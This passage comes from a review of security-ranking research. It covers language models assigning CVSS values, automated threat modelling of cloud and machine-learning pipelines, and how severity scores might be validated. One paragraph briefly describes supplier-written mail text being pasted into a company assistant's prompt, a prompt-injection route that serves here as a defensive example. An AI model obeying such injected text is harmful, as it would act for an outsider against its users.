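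Combining several models' answers helps little because the models make many of the same mistakes. All six were wrong about availability for the same 29% of flaws, and the best combinations improved on GPT-5 by only about one percentage point. Jafarikhah and colleagues attribute many of the errors to descriptions that leave out facts such as the privileges an attacker needs. The six models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may choose better values, but they can't reliably infer a fact the description omits.

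When the researchers included a flaw's CVE number in the prompt, accuracy rose sharply because the models recalled the published rating. They therefore removed the numbers. This precaution matters for any test that, like the 2024 check, compares language models' ratings with old official scores. Some flaw descriptions may still have been in the training data.

Jafarikhah and colleagues also treat the published scores as correct, although human analysts often disagree about them. A model that reproduced those scores perfectly would reproduce their errors too. It could still help a company that wants the same flaw to get the same deadline every time.

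The time that could be saved is also limited. The US database published 40,009 flaws in 2024 and fell far behind in analysing them. At five minutes each, scoring them all would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work. The database had a team of 21, so choosing CVSS values probably wasn't the main cause of the backlog. Its analysts also have to read poor or duplicate reports and identify the affected products.

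### Automating the diagram

The larger part of the work in architecture-based ranking is drawing the system and keeping the diagram current. *Semi-Automated Threat Modeling of Cloud-Based Systems Through Extracting Software Architecture* (Pecka, Ben Othmane and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates the diagram from the running system. The program reads configuration files to identify the components, security zones and access rules, and records network traffic to see which components communicate. It combines this information into a graph and flags connections that the rules don't permit. The zones become trust boundaries, and the program checks each element and flow against STRIDE and other lists of threats. It then ranks the threats by severity and by local factors such as exposure and data sensitivity.

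Pecka and colleagues planted 17 types of threat in a software pipeline that included a machine-learning model. They installed the pipeline on ordinary servers, on the container platform Kubernetes and in Amazon's cloud. Their program found all 17 types on each platform. Six existing scanners found between one and eight with their default settings. None found any of the seven threats specific to machine learning, such as a build server with permission to alter the training data. One scan took from about half a minute to just over three minutes.

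This is much faster than 25 hours of manual work, and it would suit agents whose connections change within hours. But the researchers chose and planted the threats themselves, so the perfect result mainly shows that the program detects problems they had anticipated. They also note that custom rules could have let some scanners find four of the seven machine-learning threats. The test system had only eight components, and matching traffic to components could become slow in a large, densely connected system.

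Traffic also provides only some of the information an engineer needs. In the timed run on ordinary servers, the program recorded traffic for about three minutes, which might miss a connection that a system uses once a month. For the company assistant, the program could detect that the mail server writes to the document store. It would have much more difficulty detecting from traffic alone that a supplier chose the words, or that the orchestrator later pastes them into a prompt. Someone who knows how the assistant works would have to add that information.

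### Whether highly ranked problems cause more harm

A ranking that everyone agrees on could still be wrong. CISA's figures suggest that CVSS severity alone is a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use. If 56% of flaws are High or Critical and attackers exploit 4% of all flaws, they exploit at most about 7% of High and Critical flaws. But a CVSS base score isn't meant to predict attacks, so a fairer test would compare the scores of exploited flaws with the losses that followed.

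Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) come closer to such a test in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, but with a different score. They trained a neural network to estimate severity from code, model files and threat reports, and say they validated its estimates against catalogued vulnerabilities and incident costs.

This doesn't validate CVSS, even if the new score agrees fairly well with both CVSS and costs. If its correlation with CVSS is *a* and its correlation with costs is *b*, the correlation between CVSS and costs can be anywhere in the range

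*a* × *b* ± √((1 − *a*²) × (1 − *b*²)).

If *a* and *b* are both 0.6, the range is 0.36 ± 0.64, or −0.28 to 1. CVSS scores could predict costs perfectly, or flaws with higher scores could have a slight tendency to cost less. Researchers would have to compare CVSS scores with costs directly to find out.

The evidence for architecture-based ranking is no better. Scandariato and colleagues had researchers judge whether threats were realistic, and von der Assen and colleagues compared users' lists with one by experts. Neither study followed a system to see which threats caused losses. Doing so would be difficult because a company that repairs its highest-ranked weakness may prevent the attack that would have shown the ranking was right.

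None of these studies directly compares the two methods by having some teams rank an AI system's problems by architecture and others rank them by severity. Pecka and colleagues come closest, but they counted the threats each tool detected and didn't test whether one ranking was better. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the wider field has no consensus on the state of the art.

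Researchers could test the two methods directly by giving several teams the same assistant and the same number of hours. Half the teams would work from severity scores and half from a diagram. Independent attackers would then try to exploit the assistant before anyone repaired it, and the researchers would compare the damage with each team's ranking. The trial would need many teams, because differences in skill as large as those among the STRIDE teams could easily hide the effect of the method.
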